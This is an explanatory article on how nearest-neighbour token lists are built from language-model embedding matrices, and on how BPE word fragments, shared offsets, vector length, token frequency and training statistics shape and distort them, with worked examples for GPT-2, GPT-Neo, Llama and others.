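# Nearest-neighbour token lists in language-model embedding matrices: what they show and how word fragments distort them

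## How a nearest-neighbour token list is made

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark, a number or a single byte. For every token, the model stores a vector, a row of several hundred or several thousand numbers set during training. Anyone who has the model's weights can make a token's nearest-neighbour list by comparing its vector with all the others and keeping the ten or twenty tokens whose vectors point in the most similar directions. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list for " aunt" includes " niece", " grandmother", " uncle" and " nephew".

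Such lists are easy to make, because they require only the embedding matrix and a sort, with no prompts and no run of the model. They are also persuasive. GPT-2 was never given a list of family relationships, so the neighbours of " aunt" seem to show what it learned from text. How far they do depends on several things that a printed list leaves out, starting with where the vocabulary comes from.

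### Building the vocabulary

Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words into pieces. They did this so that a translation system could build words missing from a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000, such as new German compounds.

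The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters and splits each word of a training text into characters. It counts every adjacent pair, merges the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry, replaces that pair with the new entry throughout the text, and counts again. Merges never cross word boundaries. The number of merges is the only setting, and the final vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one entry per merge.

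The sample code that Sennrich and his co-authors printed uses a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. That makes ten different letters. Without the end-of-word mark that they add to each word, the first four merges go like this:

| Merge | Pair count | New entry | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| e + s | 9 | es | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
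| es + t | 9 | est | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| l + o | 7 | lo | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| lo + w | 7 | low | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |

When two pairs tie, as "e + s" and "s + t" do at the start, the code takes the one it counted first. The vocabulary now has fourteen entries. In the corpus, "est" occurs nine times and "low" seven times, but "es" and "lo" no longer occur because longer entries have absorbed every instance. They stay in the vocabulary because BPE only adds entries, and because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has to form "lo" before it can form "low". Sennrich and colleagues noticed a real case in their own data, where every instance of "safeguar" had been merged into "safeguard".

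Large vocabularies contain thousands of these leftovers, which *Scaffold-BPE* (2024) calls "scaffold tokens". Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, give " includ", " delet" and " tremend" as examples from the tokenizer of the Qwen models. They count a token as a leftover if it seldom stands alone compared with the longer tokens built from it, and if the tokens next to it in running text are highly predictable on at least one side. The second condition excludes pieces such as "re" and "ing", which combine freely. On English web text, between 4 and 10 per cent of the plain Latin-script tokens in six current tokenizers met both conditions. Qwen had 4,784 out of 94,376, and Gemma 3 had 15,584 out of 150,426. Sun, Yang and colleagues chose the cut-offs themselves and set them differently for two families of tokenizer, so the gap between Qwen and Gemma means little, but all six tokenizers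 had at least 4,000 leftovers. Each of these fragments has a vector like any other token, so it can turn up in a neighbour list, where it is hard to interpret.

Sennrich and his co-authors marked where a word ends, but GPT-2 and many later models include the space before a word in the token. The " cat" in the middle of a sentence and the "cat" that opens a text or follows a bracket therefore have separate entries and vectors, and capitalised versions add more. For example, the nine neighbours that Calvin University lists for " her" in GPT-2 small include only four different words: " hers", " herself", "Her", " she", "She", "she", " HER", " Her" and " She".

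### One table of vectors or two

The embedding matrix stores each token's vector as a row. In GPT-2 small, it has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. When the model processes a text, it first replaces each token with its row. These vectors are static, so " bank" gets the same 768 numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The model's layers then use the surrounding text to revise the vectors into hidden states, which differ from sentence to sentence.

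These neighbour lists use only static vectors. Even before its first layer, GPT-2 adds a second vector to each static one to encode the token's position in the text. Researchers at Calvin University made lists before and after this addition. The static list for " so" contained " such" and " too". After the position vector was added, both dropped out, and the fragments " arrang" and " destro" entered the top ten.

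The unembedding matrix, at the output end of the model, also has one vector per token. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its last hidden state with that token's vector (multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results). Input rows give the first layer vectors to compute on, while output rows are used to separate likely continuations from unlikely ones. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, argued that similar words should have similar rows in both matrices, since a network should respond similarly to synonyms in its input and give similar scores to interchangeable words in its output. They recommended using a single matrix for both, which is called tying. In the recurrent networks of the time, tying reduced the number of parameters and improved prediction.

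GPT-2 is a tied model. Tying saves a larger share of parameters in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices hold 73 per cent of all parameters in Pythia-70M, an untied research model, but only 9 per cent in Pythia-2.8B. Smaller models tend to be tied and larger ones untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the smaller models that tie, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among those that learn two matrices. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters use one matrix, and those with 8 billion or more use two.

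In an untied model, a token's nearest neighbours can differ considerably between the two matrices, so anyone reporting them needs to specify which matrix they used. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in the two matrices of the same model. On average, the two lists shared 61 per cent of their entries in Pythia-2.8B, 46 per cent in one version of OLMo-1B and 37 per cent in Qwen3-8B.

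Part of the reason is that training updates the input and output matrices differently. Press and Wolf showed that in an untied network, an input row changes only when its word is the current input, so the rows of rare words seldom change. Every output row changes at every step, because each word's predicted probability is always a little too high or too low. In their small recurrent network, similarities between output rows were also closer to human judgements. On MEN, one benchmark of word relatedness, rankings by output rows had a correlation of 0.50 with the human ranking, compared with 0.26 for input rows.

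In a tied model, the input and output updates both change the same matrix, and the output updates dominate. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70 per cent of the learning signal in the first thousand steps came from the output end. The publicly released tied OLMo-1B shares 73 per cent of its neighbours with the output matrix of a related untied model and 50 per cent with that model's input matrix. The difference is smaller in their comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia (41 per cent for output and 37 per cent for input). The paired models differ in more than tying, but all three pairs show more overlap with the output matrix. A list from a tied model such as GPT-2 therefore probably reflects which tokens the model predicts in similar places more than which tokens it treats alike as input.

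### From vectors to a list

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Stretching a vector leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model had four tokens and three numbers per vector:

| Token | Vector | Length | Scaled to length 1 | Dot product with " cat" | Cosine with " cat" |
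|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 | (0.89, 0.45, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| " cats" | (4, 2, 1) | 4.58 | (0.87, 0.44, 0.22) | 10 | 0.98 |
| " dog" | (1, 2, 0) | 2.24 | (0.45, 0.89, 0) | 4 | 0.80 |
| " the" | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

To make the list for " cat", we first divide every row of the table by its length. We then multiply the scaled table by the scaled row for " cat", which gives all the cosines in one operation, and sort them from high to low. The token itself always comes first, with a cosine of 1, so we drop it and keep the next k tokens. With k = 2, the list is " cats", " dog". The procedure is the same for GPT-2 small, but the table has 50,257 rows instead of four.

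Two features of this small table carry over to real ones. First, nearest neighbours are not always mutual. The nearest token to " dog" is " cat" (0.80, with " cats" next at 0.78), but the nearest to " cat" is " cats". Second, a token gets a nearest neighbour even when it is unrelated to every other token in the table. The nearest to " the" is " cats", at 0.22, because " cats" is the only other row whose third number is above zero.

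Some people skip the division and rank by dot product. In the toy table, this puts " cats" (10) above " cat" itself (5), because the row for " cats" is twice as long. Calvin University used dot products for the GPT-2 lists quoted above, and warns in its notebook that a long row can rank high on length alone. This matters less when rows are similar in length, as they are in GPT-2 small. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, measured an average length of 3.96, with half of all rows between 3.67 and 4.25. A token with a cosine of 0.8 to " aunt" would displace " aunt" from the top of its own list only if the token's row were more than 25 per cent longer, which is uncommon. Lower down the list, where many candidates have nearly equal cosines, small differences in length can reorder the entries.

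A list can start from any vector of the right size, including one made by arithmetic. The same notebook adds the GPT-2 vectors for " his" and " she" and subtracts the one for " he". The token whose vector has the largest dot product with the result is " her". Similarly, " small" plus " biggest" minus " big" gives " smallest".

The practice of reading such lists is older than GPT-2 and comes from word vectors like those produced by word2vec, a widely used program from 2013. Word2vec also learns an input and an output matrix, but Press and Wolf point out that it returns the input vectors and that users typically ignore the output vectors. Every row belonged to a whole word, so the lists contained only words. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Second-Order Word Embeddings from Nearest Neighbor Topological Features*, print the ten nearest neighbours of "zucchini" by cosine from three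 training runs on the same newspaper text. Seven words appear in all three lists: eggplant, celery, roasted, oregano, sauce, garlic and sorbet. The rest vary with the random starting values, with cucumber in one run, pesto in another and escarole in the third. Every entry is a word, so a person can judge whether it is related to "zucchini". Researchers now use the same procedure on language models, where each row stands for a piece of text that BPE left in the vocabulary, which may not be a whole word.

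### What chance alone produces

Even a table of random numbers would give each token ten nearest neighbours, because sorting always ranks some tokens highest. Comparing the cosines from such a table with those in a real list helps show whether the real neighbours are closer than chance would produce.

When two vectors have random directions in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so the square of the first averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. (This is the cosine's typical distance from zero, though Luisto gives it as the expected cosine.) *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang,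 2013) gives the exact distribution and shows that it comes very close to a bell curve as d grows. The standard deviation is 0.036 for GPT-2 small (d = 768) and 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4,096).

A neighbour list, however, shows the best of many draws. With V tokens in the vocabulary there are about V cosines to choose from. On a bell curve, the chance that a single draw exceeds t standard deviations is less than e^(−t²/2), so the expected number of tokens beyond t is less than V · e^(−t²/2). This bound falls to one at t = √(2 ln V). Converted back to a cosine, that gives

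chance level ≈ √(2 ln V / d)

and the true best match usually lies a little under it. For GPT-2 small (V = 50,257) the formula gives 0.17, and for Llama 3.1 8B (V = 128,256) it gives 0.08. Using the bell curve itself instead of the bound brings the typical best match down to about 0.15 and 0.07. The tenth-best match in a random table of GPT-2's size would still have a cosine of about 0.13. Vocabulary size hardly counts, since it enters through a logarithm, whereas four times as many dimensions halve the chance level. A cosine of 0.12 is therefore unremarkable in GPT-2 small and well above luck in Llama 3.1 8B, and raw cosines from models of different width are not comparable.

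The threshold is higher for a search of the whole table for its closest pair, because that search compares about V²/2 pairs. Cai and colleagues treat this case, and the leading term of their result is √(4 ln V / d), which is 0.24 for GPT-2 small and 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures assume that the vectors spread evenly in all directions, but real ones do not. Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of tokens in GPT-2 small and found an average of 0.27. Two randomly chosen tokens are therefore closer, on average, than the best match in a random table, because GPT-2's vectors all share a common component. The formula can serve as a baseline for GPT-2 only after that component is subtracted.

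## How a shared offset and token frequency change the lists in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

GPT-2 small's average cosine of 0.27 is low compared with that of GPT-Neo 125M, an open model of about the same size. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, Nanda (2023) plotted the cosines between 5,000 random GPT-Neo tokens, which averaged above 0.9. The same code gave an average closer to 0.3 for GPT-2 small. Because even random tokens have such high cosines in GPT-Neo, a high cosine there does not by itself show that two tokens have similar meanings.

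The mean of GPT-Neo's token vectors is very long, and the cosine between a token's vector and this mean is most often about 0.95. The token vectors therefore have a large component in common, the shared offset, and differ only by small additions to it.

### What the offset adds to a cosine

Suppose that each token's vector is the sum of the offset, which has length m, and an individual part of length s at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two tokens are unrelated, their dot product averages zero, and only the offset contributes to the dot product of the full vectors. That contribution is m². By Pythagoras, each full vector has a squared length of m² + s², so

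expected cosine = m² / (m² + s²)

If the offset has length m and a token's individual part has typical length s, the cosine between a token and the offset is m / √(m² + s²). This is the square root of the average cosine between two tokens. In GPT-Neo, the cosine with the offset is 0.95. Its square is 0.90, which is close to the average in Nanda's histogram and implies that the offset is about three times as long as a typical individual part. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine between tokens is 0.27, which implies an offset only about 0.6 times as long as a typical individual part.

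The formula extends to tokens that are related. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, a paper on generating text by removing noise step by step, write the offset's share of the squared length as ρ. If r is the cosine between two individual parts, then

raw cosine = ρ + (1 − ρ) · r

With ρ at 0.27 for GPT-2 small and 0.90 for GPT-Neo, the same relation between two tokens produces very different raw values:

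| Cosine between individual parts | Raw cosine, GPT-2 small | Raw cosine, GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 0.17 (chance level for the best match) | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

A raw cosine of 0.9 is average in GPT-Neo, though it would be remarkably high in GPT-2 small. But the raw cosine always rises with r, so an offset that makes up the same share of every vector would not change the order of the neighbours. The offset changes the lists only when its share varies from token to token.

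### How the offset can reorder a list

A small example with two numbers per vector shows how this happens. Token a is (1, 0), and the three candidates are b = (0.8, 0.6), f = (0.7, −0.714) and c = (−1, 0). The nearest to a is b, followed by f, and c points the opposite way. We then add an offset of (0, 5) to all four vectors.

| Candidate | Cosine with a | After adding (0, 5) | After subtracting the mean |
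|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| f | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.39 |
| c | −1 | 0.923 | −1.00 |

With the offset, f ranks above b, and even c has a cosine above 0.9. All four vectors are almost vertical, so their cosines depend on small differences in tilt. Vector a leans 11.3 degrees from the vertical, f leans 9.3 degrees and b leans 8.1. The second coordinate of b has the same direction as the offset, which makes b more upright. That of f cancels part of the offset, so f leans further, towards a.

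The same can happen with numbers like GPT-Neo's. Suppose a chosen token has a cosine of 0.95 with the offset. One candidate has a cosine of 0.93 with the offset, and its individual part has a cosine of 0.5 with the chosen token's individual part. A second candidate has corresponding cosines of 0.98 and 0.2. The candidates' raw cosines with the chosen token are then 0.941 and 0.943, so the second ranks higher, despite being less related, because its vector lies closer to the offset. It would have a similar advantage in many other tokens' lists.

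### What centring repairs

Centring means subtracting the mean of all the rows from each row before taking cosines. In the example, this puts b back in first place, as the last column of the table shows. The cosines do not return to their original values because the four vectors already had a mean of about (0.38, −0.03), and centring removes that as well.

Nanda usually subtracts the mean from his data, though he does not treat this as a universal rule. He does so because cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the zero point, which has no inherent meaning in an embedding matrix. Subtracting the mean does not change the distances between tokens or differences such as " she" minus " he", because the mean cancels.

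The way the model computes its output supports this view. Subtracting the mean from every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all token scores by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they don't change. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) prove in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that centring leaves both the probabilities and the training loss unchanged.

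At the input, subtracting the mean changes what the first layer receives, but other parameters can compensate. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo both add position vectors to their token vectors, and Nanda points out that the offset is interchangeable with the average of those position vectors. Subtracting the mean from every row of GPT-2's embedding matrix and adding it to every position vector would leave the model's predictions exactly the same, but the average cosine would be close to zero instead of 0.27. The offset therefore carries no information about how tokens relate to one another, and a raw cosine that depends on it is partly arbitrary.

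*Kronecker Embeddings* centres all its matrices before comparing tokens, because without centring, related and random pairs both have high cosines and are hard to tell apart. Centring also makes the chance-level formula usable for GPT-2.

### Leading spaces and vector length in GPT-2 small

Tokens share other components besides the mean. A singular value decomposition finds them by choosing the direction along which a matrix's rows extend furthest in total, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. In GPT-2 small, the first singular direction is almost exactly the direction of the mean. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for the output matrices of three untied models, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, and that the alignment appears only after early training.

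Along GPT-2 small's second and third directions, the tokens form two clusters, one with a leading space and one without. Centring does not remove this split, so two tokens from the same cluster still share a component that reflects the space and is unrelated to meaning. This should slightly favour " dog" over "dog" in the list for " cat". For word vectors, Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 to subtract the mean and then delete the top few directions. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes this deletion but does not apply it. In GPT-2 small, deleting the top directions would probably remove much of the leading-space distinction. Whether that improves the lists depends on whether the reader is interested in words or in tokens.

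Common tokens have shorter vectors on average than rare ones, although a clump of odd tokens from web-page code also has short vectors. Coordinate 138 of the 768 tends to be higher for tokens that are common in web text. Tokens with a leading space tend to have shorter vectors than their counterparts without one, because the line between the two clusters runs partly along the mean vector.

These differences in length affect lists ranked by dot product. For a few tokens in GPT-2 small, the first entry in the list is not the token itself but the version without the space, which has a longer vector. The problem is much worse in GPT-Neo, where the raw cosines are so nearly equal that length decides the ranking, and the token with the longest vector in the vocabulary ranks first in every list.

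One can test the practice of naming a direction after its ten nearest tokens by applying it to random directions. In an informal check on GPT-2 large, which has 1,280 numbers per vector, most lists of the ten tokens with the highest cosines were a jumble, but in perhaps a fifth of the lists, many of the tokens had something in common. In one list, many were verbs in the third person singular. Another contained both " female" and " alt", whose cosine with each other is only 0.06.

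Such themes are not surprising, because verbs with the same ending share a component, so a random direction that happens to lie near a few of them will lie near others too. The fraction depends on one person's judgement of what counts as related, but it roughly indicates how often a random direction yields a list that seems to have a theme. A single coherent list of ten tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction for anything.

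### Where the offset comes from

Nanda had no firm explanation for the offset or for why the two models differ. He guessed that the offset works as a constant term that helps control the scale of the vectors inside the network. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) attribute the offset to the training method instead in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*.

Their argument starts from how the output rows change when the model predicts one token during training. Let h be the last hidden state and p the probability the model gave a particular token. Training pulls the correct token's row towards h with strength 1 − p, and pushes every other token's row away from h with strength equal to that token's p. Biś and colleagues had earlier argued that these pushes drive the vectors together in one direction, because rare tokens are almost never the correct answer and so nearly always move away from h.

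Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the pull on the correct token exactly balances the pushes on the others. Plain gradient descent multiplies every pull and push by the same step size, so individual rows move but their mean doesn't change.

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. The embedding rows of rare tokens have small gradients most of the time, so Adam enlarges their updates. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the running average was roughly proportional to a token's frequency. For the same gradient, a token 100 times rarer than another therefore gets an update about ten times as large.

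Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens: the correct token, which is common and has a probability of 0.98, and two rare tokens with 0.01 each. The common token moves by +0.02 times h and each rare one by −0.01 times h, so the updates sum to zero. If Adam multiplies the two rare updates by ten, the total becomes 0.02 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.18 times h, and the mean of the three rows moves away from h. Steps on which a rare token is correct move the mean the other way, but the two effects need not cancel. This also accounts for a finding that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk credit to Yu and colleagues (2022), that the gradients on rare tokens cause the uneven spread of the vectors.

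To test the explanation, they created Coupled Adam, a version of Adam in which all token vectors share one running average. They then trained pairs of tied models, one with Adam and one with Coupled Adam, that were otherwise identical. For each model, they measured the length of the mean token vector relative to the average length of the token vectors, and the correlation between raw cosines and human ratings on four word-similarity benchmarks.

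| Model size and training tokens | Relative length of mean (Adam / Coupled) | Correlation with human ratings (Adam / Coupled) | Correlation of vector length with frequency (Adam / Coupled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5 billion | 0.67 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.55 | −0.54 / 0.87 |
| 125M, 20 billion | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.57 | −0.66 / 0.77 |
| 760M, 20 billion | 0.73 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.58 | −0.64 / 0.81 |
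| 2.6B, 210 billion | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.54 / 0.67 | −0.52 / 0.69 |

Coupled Adam almost eliminated the offset in the smaller models. Plain gradient descent with momentum did the same in a model with 125 million parameters, as expected from the argument. The small offset that remains in the largest model may come from the tied matrix's use for input embeddings, which the derivation leaves out, but Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not test this explanation.

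With standard Adam, the offset of the 125M models grew as they trained on more text, and the agreement between their cosines and human ratings nearly disappeared. By the formula above, relative lengths of 0.67 and 0.82 correspond to average cosines of about 0.45 and 0.67. Models of the same size can therefore have very different offsets depending on how long they trained, so the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo is less surprising. The scores come from separately trained models, so they do not show how much of the lost agreement centring alone would restore.

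The effect on prediction was slight by comparison. The 2.6B model reached a test loss of 2.129 with Coupled Adam and 2.131 with standard Adam, although the two versions' raw cosines matched human ratings to different degrees. The results for these larger models come from single training runs, but the smaller models, trained three times each, showed the same pattern in their vectors.

In the last column, common tokens have shorter vectors under standard Adam, as they do in GPT-2 small, but longer ones under Coupled Adam. Since changing the optimiser reverses the relation, vector length does not directly measure how common or important a token is. The negative correlation under standard Adam makes sense if Adam moves rare tokens further along the shared offset than common ones. In that case, centring removes only the average offset, which leaves rare tokens with some of it and puts common tokens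 slightly on the opposite side. Tokens of similar frequency would therefore still have somewhat inflated cosines.

### Frequency alone can make words look similar

Researchers had already found that frequency affects cosines in word vectors, where they could test this effect more directly. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues trained vectors on English Wikipedia with the programs skip-gram word2vec, GloVe and FastText for *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022). They grouped the words by frequency and averaged the cosines of 500 random pairs for every combination of groups. Pairs of very frequent words had the highest averages with all three programs.

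To rule out the possibility that frequent words have higher cosines because they are closer in meaning, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random and trained new vectors on the result. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so if the vectors reflected only context, the average cosine would have been the same for every combination of frequency groups. Pairs of frequent words, each occurring about 10,000 times or more, still had high cosines, and other combinations tended to have lower ones. Four more shuffles gave the same pattern, and the effect appeared in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

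Valentini and colleagues also showed how much word frequency can distort measures of gender association. A common measure for a body of text is a word's cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he". They deleted sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while the count for "she" hardly changed. In the GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess".

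Language models learn by a different procedure, so their tokens may not show the same pattern. In GloVe, for instance, words of similar frequency were close to each other even when both were rare, but this was not so in the other two programs. GPT-2 small does store frequency in its vectors, however, as their lengths and coordinate 138 show, and cosine similarity cannot separate this information from the rest of the vector. Neighbouring tokens may therefore be about equally common rather than similar in meaning, so it is worth checking their frequencies before interpreting a cluster.

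### The offset in recent models

In recent models, the size of the offset depends heavily on the matrix. The output matrices that He and colleagues studied still have a positive average cosine, which disappears after centring. *Kronecker Embeddings* gives raw averages for the input matrices of several models. The averages are 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.06 for Gemma 3 1B, which are small and tied, and 0.02 for Qwen3-32B and 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3, which are untied.

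This fits Stollenwerk and colleagues' view that the offset arises at the output end, since tying carries it over to the input. But the untied models in the comparison are also far larger, and in the Coupled Adam experiments larger models mostly had relatively smaller offsets when trained on the same amount of text. Tying may therefore explain only part of the difference.

The length of the mean vector alone is a poor guide to the average cosine between token vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* highlights GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, because its mean vector has a length of 22, about 60 times that of Llama 3.2 1B. But its average cosine is 0.05, lower than Llama's 0.13. Cosines depend only on the ratio between the length of the mean vector and the lengths of the parts left after subtracting it from each token's vector. Those parts must therefore also be much longer in GPT-OSS-120B.

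Jia and colleagues took the most systematic measurements, using the uncentred input matrices of eight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 4,096 random tokens with the whole vocabulary, leaving out special tokens. The average cosines ranged from 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.030 for LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words. Two of the eight models are not fully independent, Qwen3-8B (0.0172) and a DeepSeek model built on it (0.0173).

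At this size, the offset has little effect on the top of a list. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token's nearest neighbour has an average cosine of 0.34, about four times the chance level of 0.08, and the offset accounts for less than 0.02 of that average. Most entries in a typical list of ten are much weaker matches than the first, because the number of neighbours with a cosine above 0.3 averages fewer than two for a Llama token and 0.4 for a Qwen3-8B token.

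## Why tokens become neighbours, tested against next-token statistics

The shared offset explains very little of the closeness between nearest neighbours in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors start out random, so training must have moved particular tokens together. The usual explanation is the distributional hypothesis, which says that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) traces it to linguists of the 1950s. In a language model, we can work out how training brings tokens together from the way it updates each row.

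### How training moves two rows together

Take a model with no layers at all, which scores each possible next token by the dot product of the current token's input row and the candidate's output row. Whenever " cat" comes before " slept" in the training text, gradient descent moves the row for " cat" towards the output row for " slept". It also moves the row away from the output rows of all the tokens the model predicted, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Over a whole text, this adds up to

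change in a token's row = step size × number of occurrences × (average output row of the tokens that came next − average output row that the model predicted)

Suppose there are four possible next tokens, with output rows (1, 0) for " ran", (0, 1) for " slept", (−1, 0) for " the" and (0, −1) for " a". The step size is 0.01.

| Token | " ran" | " slept" | " the" | " a" | Average next output row | Starting row | Row after one step |
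|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| " dog" | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| " of" | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | (−0.7, −0.3) | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.6, −0.2) |

The starting rows are so short that the model gives each next token a probability of roughly a quarter. The four output rows then average to about zero, so we can ignore the second term. The rows for " cat" and " dog" start in exactly opposite directions (cosine −1), and one step raises their cosine to 0.84. The same step lowers the cosine between " cat" and " of" from 0 to almost −1. The row for " dog" moves in the same direction as the row for " cat" but half as far, because " dog" occurs half as often.

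As training continues, the predictions approach the real frequencies, so the two averages cancel and the rows stop changing. If the output rows stay fixed, " cat" and " dog" have the same best row, because the same tokens follow both in the same proportions.

Two tokens can also move together without sharing any next tokens. If " slept" and " dozed" have similar output rows, a token that comes before " slept" moves in nearly the same direction as one that comes before " dozed".

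Training moves the output row for " slept" towards the rows of the tokens that come before it, so two output rows become similar when their tokens come after similar tokens.

### The Probability Signature study

Yao and Xu (*Probability Signature*, 2025) derived both rules for full language models and compared them with trained vectors. They describe each token by two distributions from the training data. The next-token distribution gives the probability that each vocabulary entry comes directly after the token, and the previous-token distribution gives the probability that each entry comes directly before it.

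Their derivation splits the model's last hidden state into the current token's own input row and everything the layers add to it. If all the weights start small, the layers have little effect on the early updates, which leaves

change in input row of s ≈ r · Σ P(t comes after s) · (output row of t)

change in output row of s ≈ r · Σ P(t comes before s) · (input row of t)

where r is the token's share of the text and the sums run over all tokens t. A remainder covers the model's own predictions and the contribution of the layers. These are the rules of the model without layers, so the derivation supports them only for the early part of training, and only if the weights start small.

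Yao and Xu first tested the idea on arithmetic, where they could control the statistics of the data. Their small networks received a number and two "anchors" between 11 and 20, and had to output the sum. In the plain version, each anchor had its own distribution of answers, and anchors of similar size soon had similar embedding rows. In a second version, all anchors had the same distribution of answers but appeared with different numbers. The rows still fell into numerical order, but more slowly, as the derivation predicts.

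A third version used modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In this version, both distributions were the same for every anchor. In a linear network, all the anchor rows came to point in almost the same direction, and the network failed at the task. But a network with a nonlinear layer learned the order, which Yao and Xu attribute to a finer statistic, namely which numbers appear with an anchor for a given answer. These experiments are good evidence that the data statistics cause the arrangement, because when Yao and Xu changed the statistics, the arrangement changed too.

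For language, Yao and Xu trained small models with the Qwen2.5 architecture, 12 layers and 512 numbers per vector. They trained a separate model on each of five subsets of the Pile, a large open collection of text: arXiv papers, PubMed Central articles, English Wikipedia, general web pages and a set of mathematics exercises. A next-token distribution is a vector with one number per vocabulary entry, so cosine can also measure how similar two distributions are. Yao and Xu could then check whether pairs of tokens with similar distributions also had similar rows. They compared input rows with next-token distributions, and output rows with previous-token distributions.

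They plotted the correlations for each subset without giving the values, and concluded that the next-token distributions strongly influence both matrices. They also sorted all pairs of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each subset into ten equal bands by the cosine similarity of their input rows. The match with the next-token distributions was much closer in the top band than in the lower ones. The same experiment with the Llama 2 architecture, which has a different tokenizer, gave similar results.

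This is encouraging for neighbour lists, which show only the most similar tokens. But the top tenth of all pairs among 10,000 tokens includes about 1,000 neighbours per token on average, so the result does not show that next-token distributions would give the same ten nearest neighbours. Frequency may also account for part of the agreement. The row of a rare token receives few updates and stays close to its random starting point, so it has low cosines with most others. A next-token distribution counted from few occurrences also tends to differ from the rest. Restricting the comparison to frequent tokens reduces this problem but does not remove it.

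The clearest case comes from the mathematics exercises, many of which involve simplifying expressions such as "(j/j\*\*4)". Here "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" are single tokens that mark denominators, and the next token is most often "\*" or ")". The four have very similar next-token distributions and very similar input rows. The vocabulary also contains "/e", which has the same form but never occurs in these exercises, and its input row is not close to theirs. Similar spelling alone therefore did not make these tokens neighbours; they also had to occur in similar places in the training text.

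### Tokens used alike

By this account, "/a" and "/b" are neighbours for the same reason as " cat" and " dog". A high cosine means that two tokens appeared in similar contexts in the training data, which is often true of synonyms but also of many other pairs, including antonyms. Almost any sentence that contains " happy" would still be grammatical with " sad" in its place.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, show this with word counts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They scored pairs of words by how similar their previous-word distributions were, giving frequent words more weight. Their selection from the top 30 words for "happy" includes "sad", "angry", "scared" and "proud". For "they", it includes "she", "it" and the names "lily", "timmy" and "tom". These lists come from the text rather than from learned vectors,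 but they show what a model would learn if its rows followed this statistic.

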